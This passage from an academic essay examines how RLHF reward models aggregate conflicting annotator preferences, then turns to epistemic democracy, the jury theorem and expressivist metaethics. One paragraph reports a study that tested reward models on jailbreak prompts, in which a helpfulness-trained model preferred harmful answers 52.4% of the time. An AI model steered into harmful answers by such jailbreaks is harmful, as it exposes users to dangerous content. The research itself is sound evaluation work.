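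On the preference reading, the same inference gives the wrong answer here. The 40% who prefer C to A want something different from what the 60% want, so their preference for C is not evidence about how many people prefer A to B. Whether B wins depends on whether somebody happened to put C on the list, which looks arbitrary.

Even on the judgement reading, C should affect the order of A and B only while data are scarce. If each answer had one true score and annotators chose as the Bradley-Terry model says, comparisons with C would improve an estimate made from limited data. With unlimited data, adding or removing C would not change the order of A and B, because both sets of comparisons would lead to the same true scores. So if the order does change when there is plenty of data, the single-score model is wrong about these annotators.

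### Paraphrases and majority labels

The result depends on how often each answer appears among the candidates, as well as on which answers appear. Halpern and colleagues define an answer's Borda score by comparing it with answers drawn at random from the candidates, so an answer has more influence on the scores if the chatbot writes it more often. In the five-ballot profile, B beats A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. With one version of each answer, C's share is a third and B wins. Suppose the chatbot then adds three paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly when they compare any two of the four versions. C is now one candidate in six, so A wins. Adding three paraphrases of B instead would also reduce C's share to a sixth, so B would lose because the chatbot had written more versions of it.

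Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They also demonstrated it using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model at first gave its highest average score to descriptions that focused on romance. After they added near-duplicates to the data and retrained the model, descriptions that focused on art scored highest. They draw no conclusion about how often duplicates cause this problem in practice.

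Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Near-copies then share a weight, and in the Paris simulation the scores barely changed when copies were added. But the remedy doesn't remove the influence of C. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, B still wins, however many paraphrases there are. Someone must also decide how to measure distance. Two answers that give the same advice, one bluntly and one kindly, could count as copies or as real alternatives, and the annotators' choices don't determine which.

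Many developers also change the voting rule when several annotators label the same pair, because they keep only the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that fitting scores to these labels produces the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories. This rule picks A in the five-ballot profile. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The winner can therefore depend on how developers collect and store the labels.

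Copeland also failed Conitzer and Sandholm's test. So developers who try to remove noise by keeping only the majority end up with a rule that is not the best estimate under any model of independent, identically distributed errors.

### How much people care

Whether A or B ought to win may depend on how much each group cares, and comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the remaining 20% gains twenty. Mentioning it adds 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

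A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't solve this. If the low-income students gained only two units each, mentioning the grant would lower average welfare by 0.4, yet every annotator would make the same choices. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also found that the standard fit does recover it when, roughly, the variation in annotators' utilities around the average follows the same pattern for every answer and is independent between answers. Random lapses of attention might satisfy this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because mentioning the grant divides people much more than ordinary advice would.

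Their experiment shows the effect of hidden context in real data. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, and the combined model did so 25.1% of the time. The combined model's single score averaged the two standards, with no record of which one applied to each comparison.

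Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that learn a range of possible scores for each answer. When the researchers judged each answer by the average of its range, the models preferred the harmful answer between 30% and 32% of the time, which was worse than before. When they instead used a score near the bottom of the range, the better of the two models preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time, and it recognised helpful answers about as well as before. The improvement came from choosing to be cautious when standards conflict. That caution is sensible for jailbreaks, but on a contested moral question it would penalise any answer that a minority strongly disliked.

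### When a single score is enough

These problems matter little when annotators agree. Halpern and colleagues say that methods based on one score have worked well on tasks where evaluators mostly agree. This is because the Bradley-Terry model can be true when there is only one annotator or everyone shares the same scores. Procaccia and colleagues note that the fit then converges on the true scores as comparisons accumulate. Many everyday requests are plausibly close to this case. If people want the same thing from a summary but disagree about which of two is better, it is reasonable to treat much of their disagreement as error.

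A correct outcome can also exist because somebody has stipulated one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that annotators might do: extend the developers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence about some independent fact, or decide the matter with authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers gave their annotators the first job when they trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. An annotator who departs from what the researchers would have said has made a mistake, so a noise model is appropriate. The estimate recovers the researchers' values, whether or not those values are right.

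Coyne thinks keeping only the majority's label may be defensible when annotators are supposed to provide evidence about an objective fact, on the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. But if developers want evidence of what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split is itself the fact they are looking for, and keeping only the majority's label discards it. If annotators instead have the authority to decide, their disagreement needn't be a sign of error.

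Coyne also finds that many instructions don't make clear which job annotators have. An annotator asked to pick the more "harmless" answer could apply company policy, her own moral view or the standards of her community. The resulting data mixes answers to several questions, as the residents' ballots on the library and the ballet could.

### Giving up the single score

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 drop the assumption that one score can represent everybody. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the highest-scoring answer with a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers beats the lottery on average in majority comparisons. They show that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that trains a model to produce answers people prefer to those of any rival model, approximates this lottery.

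If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the five-ballot profile A wins and the 40% get their last choice. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses among the answers at random. In Young's example of a cycle among 60 voters, it picks A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%. The Kemeny rule, which estimates the correct ranking, puts A last on the same ballots. Choosing at random makes little sense to someone who believes that one of the three answers is correct, because the lottery will often pick one that is less likely to be right. It makes more sense as a way of dividing influence between people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare argument for the lottery, a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no rule based on anonymous comparisons has a substantially smaller worst-case loss of total welfare when each annotator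 follows a Bradley-Terry model of her own.

Four contributors to Halpern and colleagues' survey published another method in 2025. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. For the five-ballot profile, the set would contain two models, one ranking A, B, C with 60% weight and one ranking B, C, A with 40% weight. This describes the annotators perfectly, but the developers still have to decide how the chatbot should use the two models. It could pick one at random each time, present both answers, or let users choose.

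Personalisation learns a score for each user from a handful of her choices. Users in the larger group would get A and the others would get B. This suits questions like the tone of a reply, where one person's answer needn't affect anyone else's. It doesn't settle which requests a chatbot should refuse from everyone, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce what users already believe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between social choice and methods such as personalisation and maximal lotteries still rest on preprints and are not established practice.

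Some researchers would instead change what annotators are asked. Halpern and colleagues describe work from 2026 showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one evenly divided between strong opposing views, but that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions. For example, suppose each annotator in the five-ballot profile compares A with B and then A with C. If the 60% majorities for A came from independent errors around shared scores, about 36% of people would choose A both times, compared with 60% if they came from two groups who make no errors.

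A result near 60% would show that the disagreement is stable, not random error as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. There could still be a correct answer. Doctors who trained at two different schools might also disagree in a stable way, and one school might be wrong. But to treat the 40% as mistaken, we would need a reason besides the size of the majority to think the 60% are better at finding the truth.

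## Can the jury theorem be applied to moral questions?

The size of a majority is evidence that it is right only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that they are, and some philosophers, who call themselves epistemic democrats, think this is true of real voters even on moral questions. They value elections and parliaments for tending to make correct decisions, not only for being fair.

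In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann argue that the theorem applies to much of real politics. They are mainly interested in ordinary facts that science can establish. Schamberger replies that parliaments can leave many of these facts to experts, who know more about climate change or the effects of a tax cut. Legislators themselves have to decide what the law should be, and that involves values. If the theorem covered only factual questions, it would do little to justify parliaments.

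### Three standards of correctness

Goodin and Spiekermann think the theorem would apply under any of three accounts of moral correctness, so they don't say which is true. Two are realism and conventionalism, as explained above. The third, majoritarianism, is meant for communities whose members have different values. Each set of values has its own correct answer to a question about euthanasia, for example, and the correct decision for the community is the one that is correct by the larger group's values, within limits that prevent majority tyranny.

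On all three accounts, the correct answer is settled before the vote, as the theorem requires. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, add that the answer must be reasonably stable, or voters have nothing fixed to track. For Goodin and Spiekermann, the correct option only has to be better than the others on the agenda, so a parliament can decide correctly even if nobody proposes the ideal law.

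Some critics doubt that political questions have true answers. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks few people hold this doubt in a form that causes trouble. He uses "moral truth" to mean only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Rejecting moral truth in this sense would require believing that nothing is just or unjust, which hardly anyone does.

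Schamberger grants that each of the three accounts supplies a correct outcome. His objection is about the voters. If realism is true, we have reason to doubt that voters are more likely than not to find the correct answer. If conventionalism or majoritarianism is true, the answer is easier to find, but many legislators aren't trying to find it.

### Are voters better than a coin toss?

Goodin and Spiekermann think the theorem requires very little of voters. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question votes at random and is right half the time. Even a little relevant information should raise her odds above that, and they find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance.

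Schamberger answers with Estlund's point that ignorance may leave a voter no worse than a coin toss, but a shared prejudice such as racism or sexism pushes many voters towards the same wrong answer. In a hypothetical parliament of 601 members, 421 have a 60% chance of being right on some question, while the other 180 share a prejudice that cuts their chance to 20%. Average competence is then 48%, and the majority is right only about 15% of the time, even though 70% of the members are better than a coin toss. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that giving every adult a vote dilutes prejudice by making the electorate more diverse. This works if people's biases point in different directions and cancel out, but it doesn't help against a prejudice that most of the electorate shares.

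The theorem could count for or against majorities on moral questions, depending on how competent the voters are. One of Mulligan's examples shows why their competence matters. Sally has studied the arguments about abortion as carefully as anyone could and reached a conclusion, and the government offers to let her set the country's abortion policy alone. Mulligan thinks she should refuse, even if she expects the voters to choose the policy she believes is wrong, because a large group is better than she is at finding the truth.

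A majority of 10,001 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. Sally should refuse in the first case and accept in the second. Mulligan compares her to a parent who doubts that vaccines are safe but vaccinates her child anyway, out of respect for the scientific consensus. But that parent can check how many vaccinated children fell ill, and it is hard to think of anything Sally could check to learn whether voters have a 51% or a 49% chance of being right about abortion.

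Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, argues that this difficulty is general and compares it to an old problem about thermometers. A chemist needs an accurate thermometer to know the temperature of some water, but she needs to know the temperature of the water to check that the thermometer is accurate. Likewise, we would need to know that an election was reliable to know that its result was just, but we would need to know what was just to check that the election was reliable. Estlund made a similar point in 1993, in a passage that Williams quotes. Estlund worried less that voters fall below the threshold of one half than that nobody can establish publicly whether they do.

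One way out is to examine the voters instead of the result. If they were sincere, well informed and independent, we might trust their decision without knowing in advance what it should have been. Goodin and Spiekermann apply this reasoning in reverse to the 2016 Brexit referendum, arguing that campaign lies undermined the vote. Williams agrees that the lies are a reason to doubt the result. But they don't prove it was wrong because, as he points out, they may have changed too few votes to matter, or may even have cancelled out some other mistake and led voters to the right answer by accident.

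Another approach is to test voters on questions with known answers. William Berger and Adam Sales tried this in 2019 with survey data on American presidential elections since 1980. According to their statistical model, voters picked the candidate who was better for economic growth more often than not, and if they had judged the economy at random, the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections. Williams objects that the candidate who is best for growth isn't always the right candidate, since other considerations sometimes matter more. The test is even weaker for moral questions, because the ability to recognize a recession is no evidence that someone can judge a moral question such as euthanasia well.

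Estlund suggests judging democracies by whether they avoid "primary bads" such as war, famine, genocide and economic collapse. He argues that success at this is some reason to expect them to do well on other questions. Williams replies that people disagree about what belongs on the list and which actual events count. He adds that success may not carry over to other questions, just as a thermometer can be accurate at the boiling point of water and wrong at every other temperature. This second objection would also apply to a longer list. Nearly everyone wants to avoid famine, so we can learn little from a record of avoiding it about questions on which people's values divide.

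Williams still leaves room for evaluation. He prefers what he calls coherentist solutions, which give neither the procedure nor its results priority. Estlund thinks democracy can do better than a coin toss, but he wouldn't use the jury theorem to show it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he says there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to democracy, and puts his hopes in discussion instead.

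### What disagreement between parliaments shows

Schamberger tests the jury theorem's conditions by comparing parliaments with one another, a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

1. If moral realism is true, moral facts don't differ from country to country or change from one year to the next.
2. If the theorem's conditions hold, each parliament is almost certain to choose the correct option.
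3. Parliaments that face the same moral question should therefore nearly always agree, and should rarely reverse themselves.
4. In fact, some have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion on most political issues keeps changing.
5. So if moral realism is true, the theorem's conditions don't hold.

A calculation supports the third step. Suppose two parliaments of 601 members, each with the 99.3% accuracy worked out earlier for a competence of 55%, decide the same question independently. They reach opposite answers only 1.4% of the time. Disagreement also implies a minimum number of errors. If 75 countries forbid something and 25 permit it, and the same answer is correct everywhere, then at least 25 countries are wrong.

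Agreement doesn't limit the number of errors, because all hundred countries could be wrong together. Schamberger accepts that Western democracies agree on a lot, including the abolition of slavery and freedom of religion, and that we have good reason to think these decisions are correct. But we think abolition was correct because we think slavery is wrong, and the number of parliaments that agree adds little to that reason. His sample of disagreements is also somewhat unfair to democracy, because parliaments spend their time on open questions and stop debating a matter once every country has settled it.

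The argument also shows only that some condition of the theorem fails, as Schamberger says, not that legislators are incompetent. The failed condition could be independence. Suppose the members of each parliament have a competence of 55% but copy five leaders in equal blocs, as in the earlier example of 105 voters. Two such parliaments would disagree on 48% of questions, even though every member is better than a coin toss.

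### Three replies on behalf of realism

Schamberger considers the reply that democracy only needs to be more reliable than its rivals. Dictatorships and theocracies disagree with one another even more than democracies do, which might suggest that democracies are closer to the truth. He concedes that democracies disagree less but thinks this doesn't help, because anyone who uses the theorem to defend even this modest claim must still explain why democracies disagree so much.

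The modest claim can be defended with a modest theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that the jury theorems which make huge groups infallible rest on inappropriate premises, but that others have defensible premises and still show groups doing better than their members. If parliaments were right 65% of the time and dictators 55%, two parliaments would disagree on about 46% of questions and two dictators on about 50%. We should then expect wide disagreement even among parliaments, and about a third of their decisions would be wrong. But two parliaments that were each right only 35% of the time would also disagree on about 46% of questions, so greater agreement among democracies is as good evidence that they are usually wrong as that they are usually right.

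A second reply is that democracies are young and will converge later. Same-sex marriage is the best example. When Schamberger wrote, the number of countries allowing it was growing, and no parliament had repealed its own decision to legalise it. The theorem fits this pattern well. As members' competence rises from 45% to 55%, a parliament of 601 goes from almost always wrong to almost always right. So if competence on this question rose everywhere but at different speeds, countries would disagree for a few decades, but each parliament would switch only once, around the time its members' competence passed 50%.

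Anyone who explains the pattern this way has to accept that, by the same theorem, parliaments were almost certain to be wrong before they switched. They also need some way to tell progress from decline, since falling competence would produce an equally orderly convergence on the wrong answer. Schamberger's example is the recent tendency of many Western states to restrict immigration and asylum, a convergence that he presumes most political philosophers would call a decline. He sees little convergence on economic and social policy, which swings back and forth as governments change. This is hard to reconcile with competence that rises steadily past one half.

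Schamberger thinks the strongest reply is that moral facts vary with local circumstances, so two parliaments could pass opposite laws and both be correct. A realist can hold that lying is usually wrong but permissible when it saves a life. A utilitarian, who judges laws by how well they satisfy people's preferences and interests, might favour public money for churches in a very religious country and oppose it in a secular one. A rich country in a slump might be right to raise public spending, while a heavily indebted country would be wrong to do the same.

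He accepts all this but doubts that it explains much. Countries differ most on abortion, euthanasia, immigration and same-sex marriage, yet utilitarians rarely recommend one law for one country and the opposite law for another. The people these laws directly affect have so much at stake that local differences in everyone else's preferences seldom change which law utilitarians recommend.

To test the reply further, Schamberger imagines the British and American legislatures changing places. The politicians have lived in their new country long enough to know its institutions and culture, and they and their families will stay for good, so they will have to live with what they decide. If laws differ because circumstances differ, the British members should now vote much as the Americans did. Schamberger instead expects them to spend more on health care, education and social protection, cut the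 military budget, abolish school prayers and shorten most prison sentences. He expects the Americans to push British policy the other way, and he thinks members of the Swedish parliament would change America even more than the British would.

This is a conjecture, and a defender could reject it, but ordinary elections already provide a version of the experiment. When a new party takes power, policy often changes sharply even though the country's wealth, religion and institutions are the same as they were the week before, so local circumstances can't explain the change.

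Differences in the options put to a vote explain some of the remaining disagreement. Goodin and Spiekermann count a decision as correct if it picks the best option on offer, so one parliament can be right to pass a careful euthanasia bill and another right to reject a careless one. This explanation is weaker when the disagreement lasts for decades, because a parliament that wanted a better bill could have written one in that time.

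A determined realist could still hold that moral facts are so sensitive to local conditions that most of the variation in laws is correct. Schamberger doesn't rule this out, but he points out that if Goodin and Spiekermann took this view, they would have to give up their claim that the theorem works on a broad range of metaethical views. More familiar kinds of realism, including the utilitarianism that Goodin himself favours, allow for little such sensitivity. The moral facts would also be harder to find, because a voter could no longer learn much from what had proved right elsewhere.

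### Realism without a complete ranking

Value pluralism gives realists another explanation of why parliaments disagree. A pluralist can believe that moral facts are objective and the same everywhere, but deny that they rank every pair of options. Mulligan takes from the philosopher Robert Talisse the idea of "no fault" disagreement, in which two people give opposite answers to a moral question and neither is wrong. Each correctly recognizes a good that is at stake and how much it matters, but the two goods have no common measure. One country might permit euthanasia out of respect for personal choice, and another might forbid it to protect people who would feel pressed to die. If those goods are incommensurable, neither parliament has made a mistake, and a country that changes its law needn't have been wrong under either law.

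This explains the disagreement without giving up competence, universal moral facts or independence, but it implies that the questions on which parliaments disagree have no correct outcome. Lamprecht's commander, who had to choose between the cathedral at Chartres and the lives of his soldiers, illustrates which votes can still be evidence. Suppose he has three plans. The first saves the cathedral but loses ten soldiers, the second saves it but loses twelve, and the third, a retreat, gives up the cathedral but loses no one. The first plan is plainly better than the second, so if his officers are competent, their vote between those two is good evidence. Between the first plan and the retreat, neither option is correct, so the officers' competence is undefined and a majority of 60% or 90% is evidence only of what they favour.

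The theorem therefore still applies to a pluralist's moral questions when one option is better in some respect and worse in none, or when the goods at stake can be compared, but such questions seldom divide a country. Goodin and Spiekermann themselves seem to relax their assumptions here. Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020) observes that their book relies on an independent standard of political truth except in its chapters on pluralism and factionalism.

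Pluralism also threatens the fallback of holding a fair vote when no option is correct. One reason, as Mulligan pointed out, is that fairness is another value to weigh against the others. Another is that pluralists say conflicts between incommensurable goods have no uniquely rational resolution, and much of social choice theory is an attempt to supply one. Mulligan answers that the "rational" conditions social choice theorists place on voting rules may involve a different kind of rationality from the one pluralists deny.

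His suggestion that fair treatment has a value of a different order also has some merit. A fair vote favours neither the cathedral nor the soldiers, because the officers can realise the value of fairness whichever side wins. Once they have voted, fairness gives them a reason to carry out the result without having to weigh art against lives. The suggestion works less well when holding the vote would itself do harm. If the commander must act within minutes and a vote would take an hour, fairness conflicts with saving lives, and a pluralist has no more of a formula for that conflict than for the original one.

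### When legislators aren't trying to answer the question

Conventionalists and majoritarians can easily explain disagreement between parliaments. Norms and majorities differ from country to country and change over time, so correct decisions should too. Competence is also less of a worry, because legislators can learn what most people want from opinion polls and which values prevail in their society from advisers.

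Schamberger objects that many legislators don't use this information to decide how to vote. Some see themselves as delegates who should follow public opinion. Others vote for what they think is in the national interest, or follow their conscience, as some constitutions require. Many just vote with their party. He calls this the "mixed-motivation problem", a name he borrows from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. A member's conscience may happen to lead her to the option that her community's norms recommend, but he thinks such coincidences are probably rare.

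Votes that match public opinion can't be very rare on a yes-or-no question, because a member who ignores public opinion will still match it about half the time unless something pushes her against it. Suppose only 60 members of a 601-seat parliament try to do what the public wants, each with an 80% chance of judging it correctly, and the other 541 vote for unrelated reasons. If those 541 votes are independent coin tosses, they largely cancel out, and the majority matches public opinion about 93% of the time. The theorem's arithmetic depends on how often votes are correct, whatever the members' motives.

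Mixed motives reduce the majority's reliability much more when members with the same motive vote together. If 310 of the 541 members belong to one disciplined party, that party wins every vote, and the 60 who follow the public make no difference. Shared moral convictions have a similar effect. If most legislators oppose the death penalty on principle and most citizens support it, parliament will keep missing the majoritarian answer, however carefully its members think. Schamberger is right that the theorem can't be taken for granted under these two standards, but the failure of independence is a stronger reason for this than the variety of motives.

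Another weakness of conventionalism is that it provides a correct answer only where there is fairly broad consensus about values, and the moral questions that reach a vote tend to be those on which consensus has broken down. A country evenly divided over euthanasia, for example, may have no prevailing norm for anyone to estimate.

Majoritarianism does better on divided questions, especially in a referendum. Schamberger notes that the political theorist Nicholas Miller, and later Christian List and Spiekermann, developed versions of the theorem for this case. A voter no longer has to know what is good for everybody, only which option is right from her own point of view. Say that option A is right for 60% of voters and B for the rest, and that each voter has a 70% chance of recognising which is right for her. A then gets 42% of the vote from people who judge correctly and 12% from people who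 should have chosen B. With 54% in all, A is almost certain to win in a large electorate. In general, if a share s of voters would be better served by A and each has competence c, A's expected share of the vote is

1/2 + (2s − 1)(2c − 1)/2,

which is above one half whenever s and c both are.

This result does involve a correct outcome, and individual votes can be mistaken. But the correct outcome is the one that suits most people, and opponents of euthanasia or abortion hardly think they are arguing about what suits most people. Schamberger objects that both standards leave little room for criticism. If most citizens reject same-sex marriage from their own point of view, a majoritarian has to say that banning it is correct, even if she supports it herself. She can criticize parliament for misreading the majority, but she can't object that the majority is unjust.

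Goodin and Spiekermann's limits on tyranny are meant to prevent the worst cases. But if those limits hold even when the majority rejects them, something other than the majority's view makes them correct, and the most obvious candidate is a moral fact of the kind realists believe in. Voters would then have to be competent to judge that fact too, so the problem of prejudice returns in the cases where minorities need protection.

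Schamberger asks defenders of epistemic democracy to say what makes a political decision correct and to repair the account they choose, but he doesn't claim to have refuted their view. Defenders also face objections other than Schamberger's dilemma. Hannon, for example, defends epistemic democracy against the charges that it undermines itself and that it stakes the case for democracy on a gamble.

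Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, would abandon the project. He accepts the mathematics of jury theorems but argues that theorems about finding external truths don't bear on elections, because we ask voters in elections what they want. If we wanted their estimates of what would do most for the general welfare over the next four years, we would have to print that question on the ballot, and Horn expects that many people would ignore it and answer the usual one. Goodin and Spiekermann argue that value judgements may be true or false, but Horn replies that what a person wants is usually not a judgement about good effects. In his view, a vote is correct if it reflects what the voter wants, and an election result is correct if the procedure was fair and the count was accurate.

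Horn's account fits a choice between two candidates, his main example, better than it fits a referendum on abortion. Mulligan cites research from around 1980 which found that Americans tend to vote for what they think is good for the country, even when it goes against their own interests. Such a voter wants her side to win, as Horn says, but she wants this because of a belief that could be false. Treating her vote as a mere preference ignores that belief, which she would defend in an argument.

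## If value judgements express attitudes

A voter who supports legal abortion gives reasons for her view and thinks her opponents are mistaken. Expressivists agree that she does both, but they hold that her moral conviction is an attitude, such as approval or a plan, rather than a description of a fact.

In an early version of the view, A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that in calling an action right or wrong, "I am not making any factual statement" (quoted in Ridge 2003, *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*). Charles Stevenson then explained how people who are not stating facts can still disagree. They disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their attitudes can't all be satisfied. In one of his examples, two people plan to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other doesn't. Stevenson thought moral arguments usually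 involve both beliefs and attitudes. Someone who opposes euthanasia because she expects doctors to abuse the law might change her attitude if she learned that they don't. But two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree in attitude, in which case more evidence wouldn't settle their dispute.

Stevenson's diners are in the same position as Mulligan's friends, which suggests a simple objection to the judgement reading. If a Yes vote only expresses support for legal euthanasia, there is no correct outcome for it to report. The vote can still be a noisy report of the voter's attitude, because some voters misread the question or tick the wrong box. A statistician could therefore use the ballots to estimate how many people really support legalisation, but that estimate would not settle whether the law should change.

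Ayer would probably have accepted this objection. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, says Ayer would happily have agreed that neither truth nor degrees of certainty apply to moral judgements. Most expressivists since Ayer have wanted to keep both.

### Earning the right to talk about truth

Simon Blackburn calls his version of expressivism quasi-realism. It starts from attitudes and tries to justify what ordinary speakers say about moral truth and error. It relies mainly on a minimal notion of truth, on which "It is true that euthanasia should be legal" means no more than "Euthanasia should be legal", so anyone entitled to make the claim is also entitled to call it true. Allan Gibbard, who identifies moral judgements with plans, likewise says that he genuinely believes pain is bad, and offers his theory as an account of what that belief consists in.

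The jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and a quasi-realist can say there is one. To a quasi-realist, "Euthanasia should be legal even if the referendum rejects it" is itself a moral claim. It expresses support for legal euthanasia even if most people vote No.

She can also say that voters are competent. A ballot is right if the option it supports is right, so "Voters are right 60% of the time" combines her own moral views with an ordinary observation about how people vote. She may even have reason to defer to them. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* quotes a passage in which Blackburn lists qualities he admires, including information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He knows that people who lack these qualities form bad opinions, and he can't exempt himself. If an expressivist who thinks this way finds that thousands of well-informed, sensitive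 people disagree with her, she could reasonably conclude that she is probably the one who lacks some of these qualities.

A quasi-realist can therefore state the theorem's assumptions in the same words as a realist. The simple objection doesn't refute her, but people with different moral standards will apply those words very differently.

### One set of ballots, two correct outcomes

Suppose Ruth cares most about personal choice and Omar about protecting life. They have given opposite answers to 100 earlier questions put to the same electorate, and on average 60% of the ballots agreed with Ruth. From these records, Ruth estimates the voters' competence at 0.6 and Omar estimates it at 0.4.

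Now 101 people vote on a new bill of the same kind, 55 for it and 46 against. Neither Ruth nor Omar has read the bill, so each starts out thinking it is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the voters are independent, only the margin of nine votes matters. For Ruth, the ballots are (0.6/0.4)^9, or about 38, times as probable if the bill is right as if it is wrong, so she becomes 97% sure that it is right. Omar's ratio is the inverse of hers, so he becomes 97% sure that it is wrong. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked anything about the voters. If more people voted in the same proportions, Ruth and Omar would each become more certain, in opposite directions.

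Few people disagree this much. Suppose instead that Ruth and Omar agreed on 80 of the 100 questions. The typical voter sided with both of them on 56 of those 80, and with Ruth on 12 of the other 20. Ruth would then put the voters' overall competence at 68%, and Omar at 64%. On most questions, both should treat a majority vote as evidence for the same answer. But if they can tell that the new bill is the kind that divides them, the relevant figures are 60% for Ruth and 40% for Omar again. Referendums are often held on bills of that kind.

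Two realists with these opinions would do the same calculations but understand their disagreement differently. A realist thinks the voters' true competence depends on moral facts independent of both Ruth's standard and Omar's, so at least one of them has the wrong figure. As a quasi-realist, Ruth also says that Omar's figure is wrong, and she doesn't just mean "wrong for me". But she is applying her own standard when she says so, and no further fact makes it the right standard.

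On Ridge's 2003 account, a speaker who calls an action good expresses a favourable attitude to whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend, and a belief that this advisor would recommend the action. Her own attitudes determine which kind of advisor counts. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect who, according to the philosopher Richard Holton, thought reason and knowledge deeply harmful. A Muggletonian might rate voters who had studied a bill as less competent than voters who hadn't.

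This makes it hard to justify the result to Omar as an estimate. A losing voter has reason to doubt herself if she accepts the noise model, but Omar has no reason to accept Ruth's. An official who tells him that the majority is probably right has already taken Ruth's side. A realist official might not convince him either, since she would face Williams's thermometer problem, but her claim could be correct whatever standard anyone held. Among people who share Ruth's standard, the estimate is as useful to expressivists as to realists.

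### Probabilities with a moral condition

When Ruth used the ballots as evidence, she compared their probability if the bill is right with their probability if it is wrong. She wasn't asserting either moral claim, so the words "the bill is right" didn't express approval of the bill, and an expressivist has to explain what they mean there.

Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem. Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to Gottlob Frege. A standard example is "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." A person can accept this without disapproving of lying. If she also accepts that lying is wrong, she must accept the conclusion that getting her little brother to lie is wrong. This argument is valid only if "lying is wrong" means the same thing when she asserts it as it does after "if". Expressivists must therefore say what attitude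 the whole conditional expresses, and why accepting the premises but rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent.

Gibbard's solution uses pairs, each combining a complete way the world might be with a complete set of norms or, in his later work, a complete plan. "Euthanasia is permissible" holds in a pair if the norms in that pair permit euthanasia in that world. A conditional rules out any pair in which its first half holds and its second half doesn't. A moral sentence therefore has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Lennertz (2019), in *Noncognitivism and the Frege‐Geach Problem in Formal Epistemology*, argues that many theorists of probability also face a Frege-Geach problem, because they are committed to a similar view of thoughts that something is likely.

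If we assign probabilities to Gibbard's pairs, we can write down a noise model for a moral question and see what an expressivist would learn from a vote. Suppose a voter gives 70% probability to norms that permit euthanasia if legal safeguards work, and 30% to norms that always forbid it. She thinks the safeguards are as likely to work as to fail, whichever norms are correct. Her probability that euthanasia is permissible is therefore 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Then a large majority of people who know the health system vote Yes, which makes her 90% sure that the safeguards work. Her probability that euthanasia is permissible rises to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

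No majority, however large, could raise it above 70%. How people vote is a fact about the world, and this voter hasn't connected facts about the world to the norms, so she can learn only about the safeguards from the vote. She could have made a connection beforehand. For example, she might think norms are more likely to be correct if imaginative and well-informed people accept them, as Blackburn's remarks suggest. A realist also needs such a connection, but can try to explain it by describing how people detect moral facts. The expressivist has to base it on her own admiration for certain kinds of people, and Omar may admire other kinds.

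### Certainty and importance

Giving 70% probability to a set of norms makes sense only if people can be more or less certain of moral claims. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith argued that such degrees of certainty are a problem for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires or similar states, not beliefs. Expressivists usually hold this view.

Smith points out that moral judgements vary in certainty, in importance, and in how well they survive new information. A person might be almost certain that dropping litter is slightly wrong, while only suspecting that eating meat is very wrong. But desires vary only in their strength and in how stable that strength is. Stability can represent how well a judgement survives new information, but strength can't represent both how certain someone is and how important she thinks the matter is.

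This distinction matters for voting rules too. If more confident voters are more often right, a rule designed to find the correct outcome should give their ballots more weight. A rule designed to maximise welfare should instead give more weight to voters with more at stake. If we know only that someone strongly favours a bill, we can't tell which of these reasons for extra weight applies to her.

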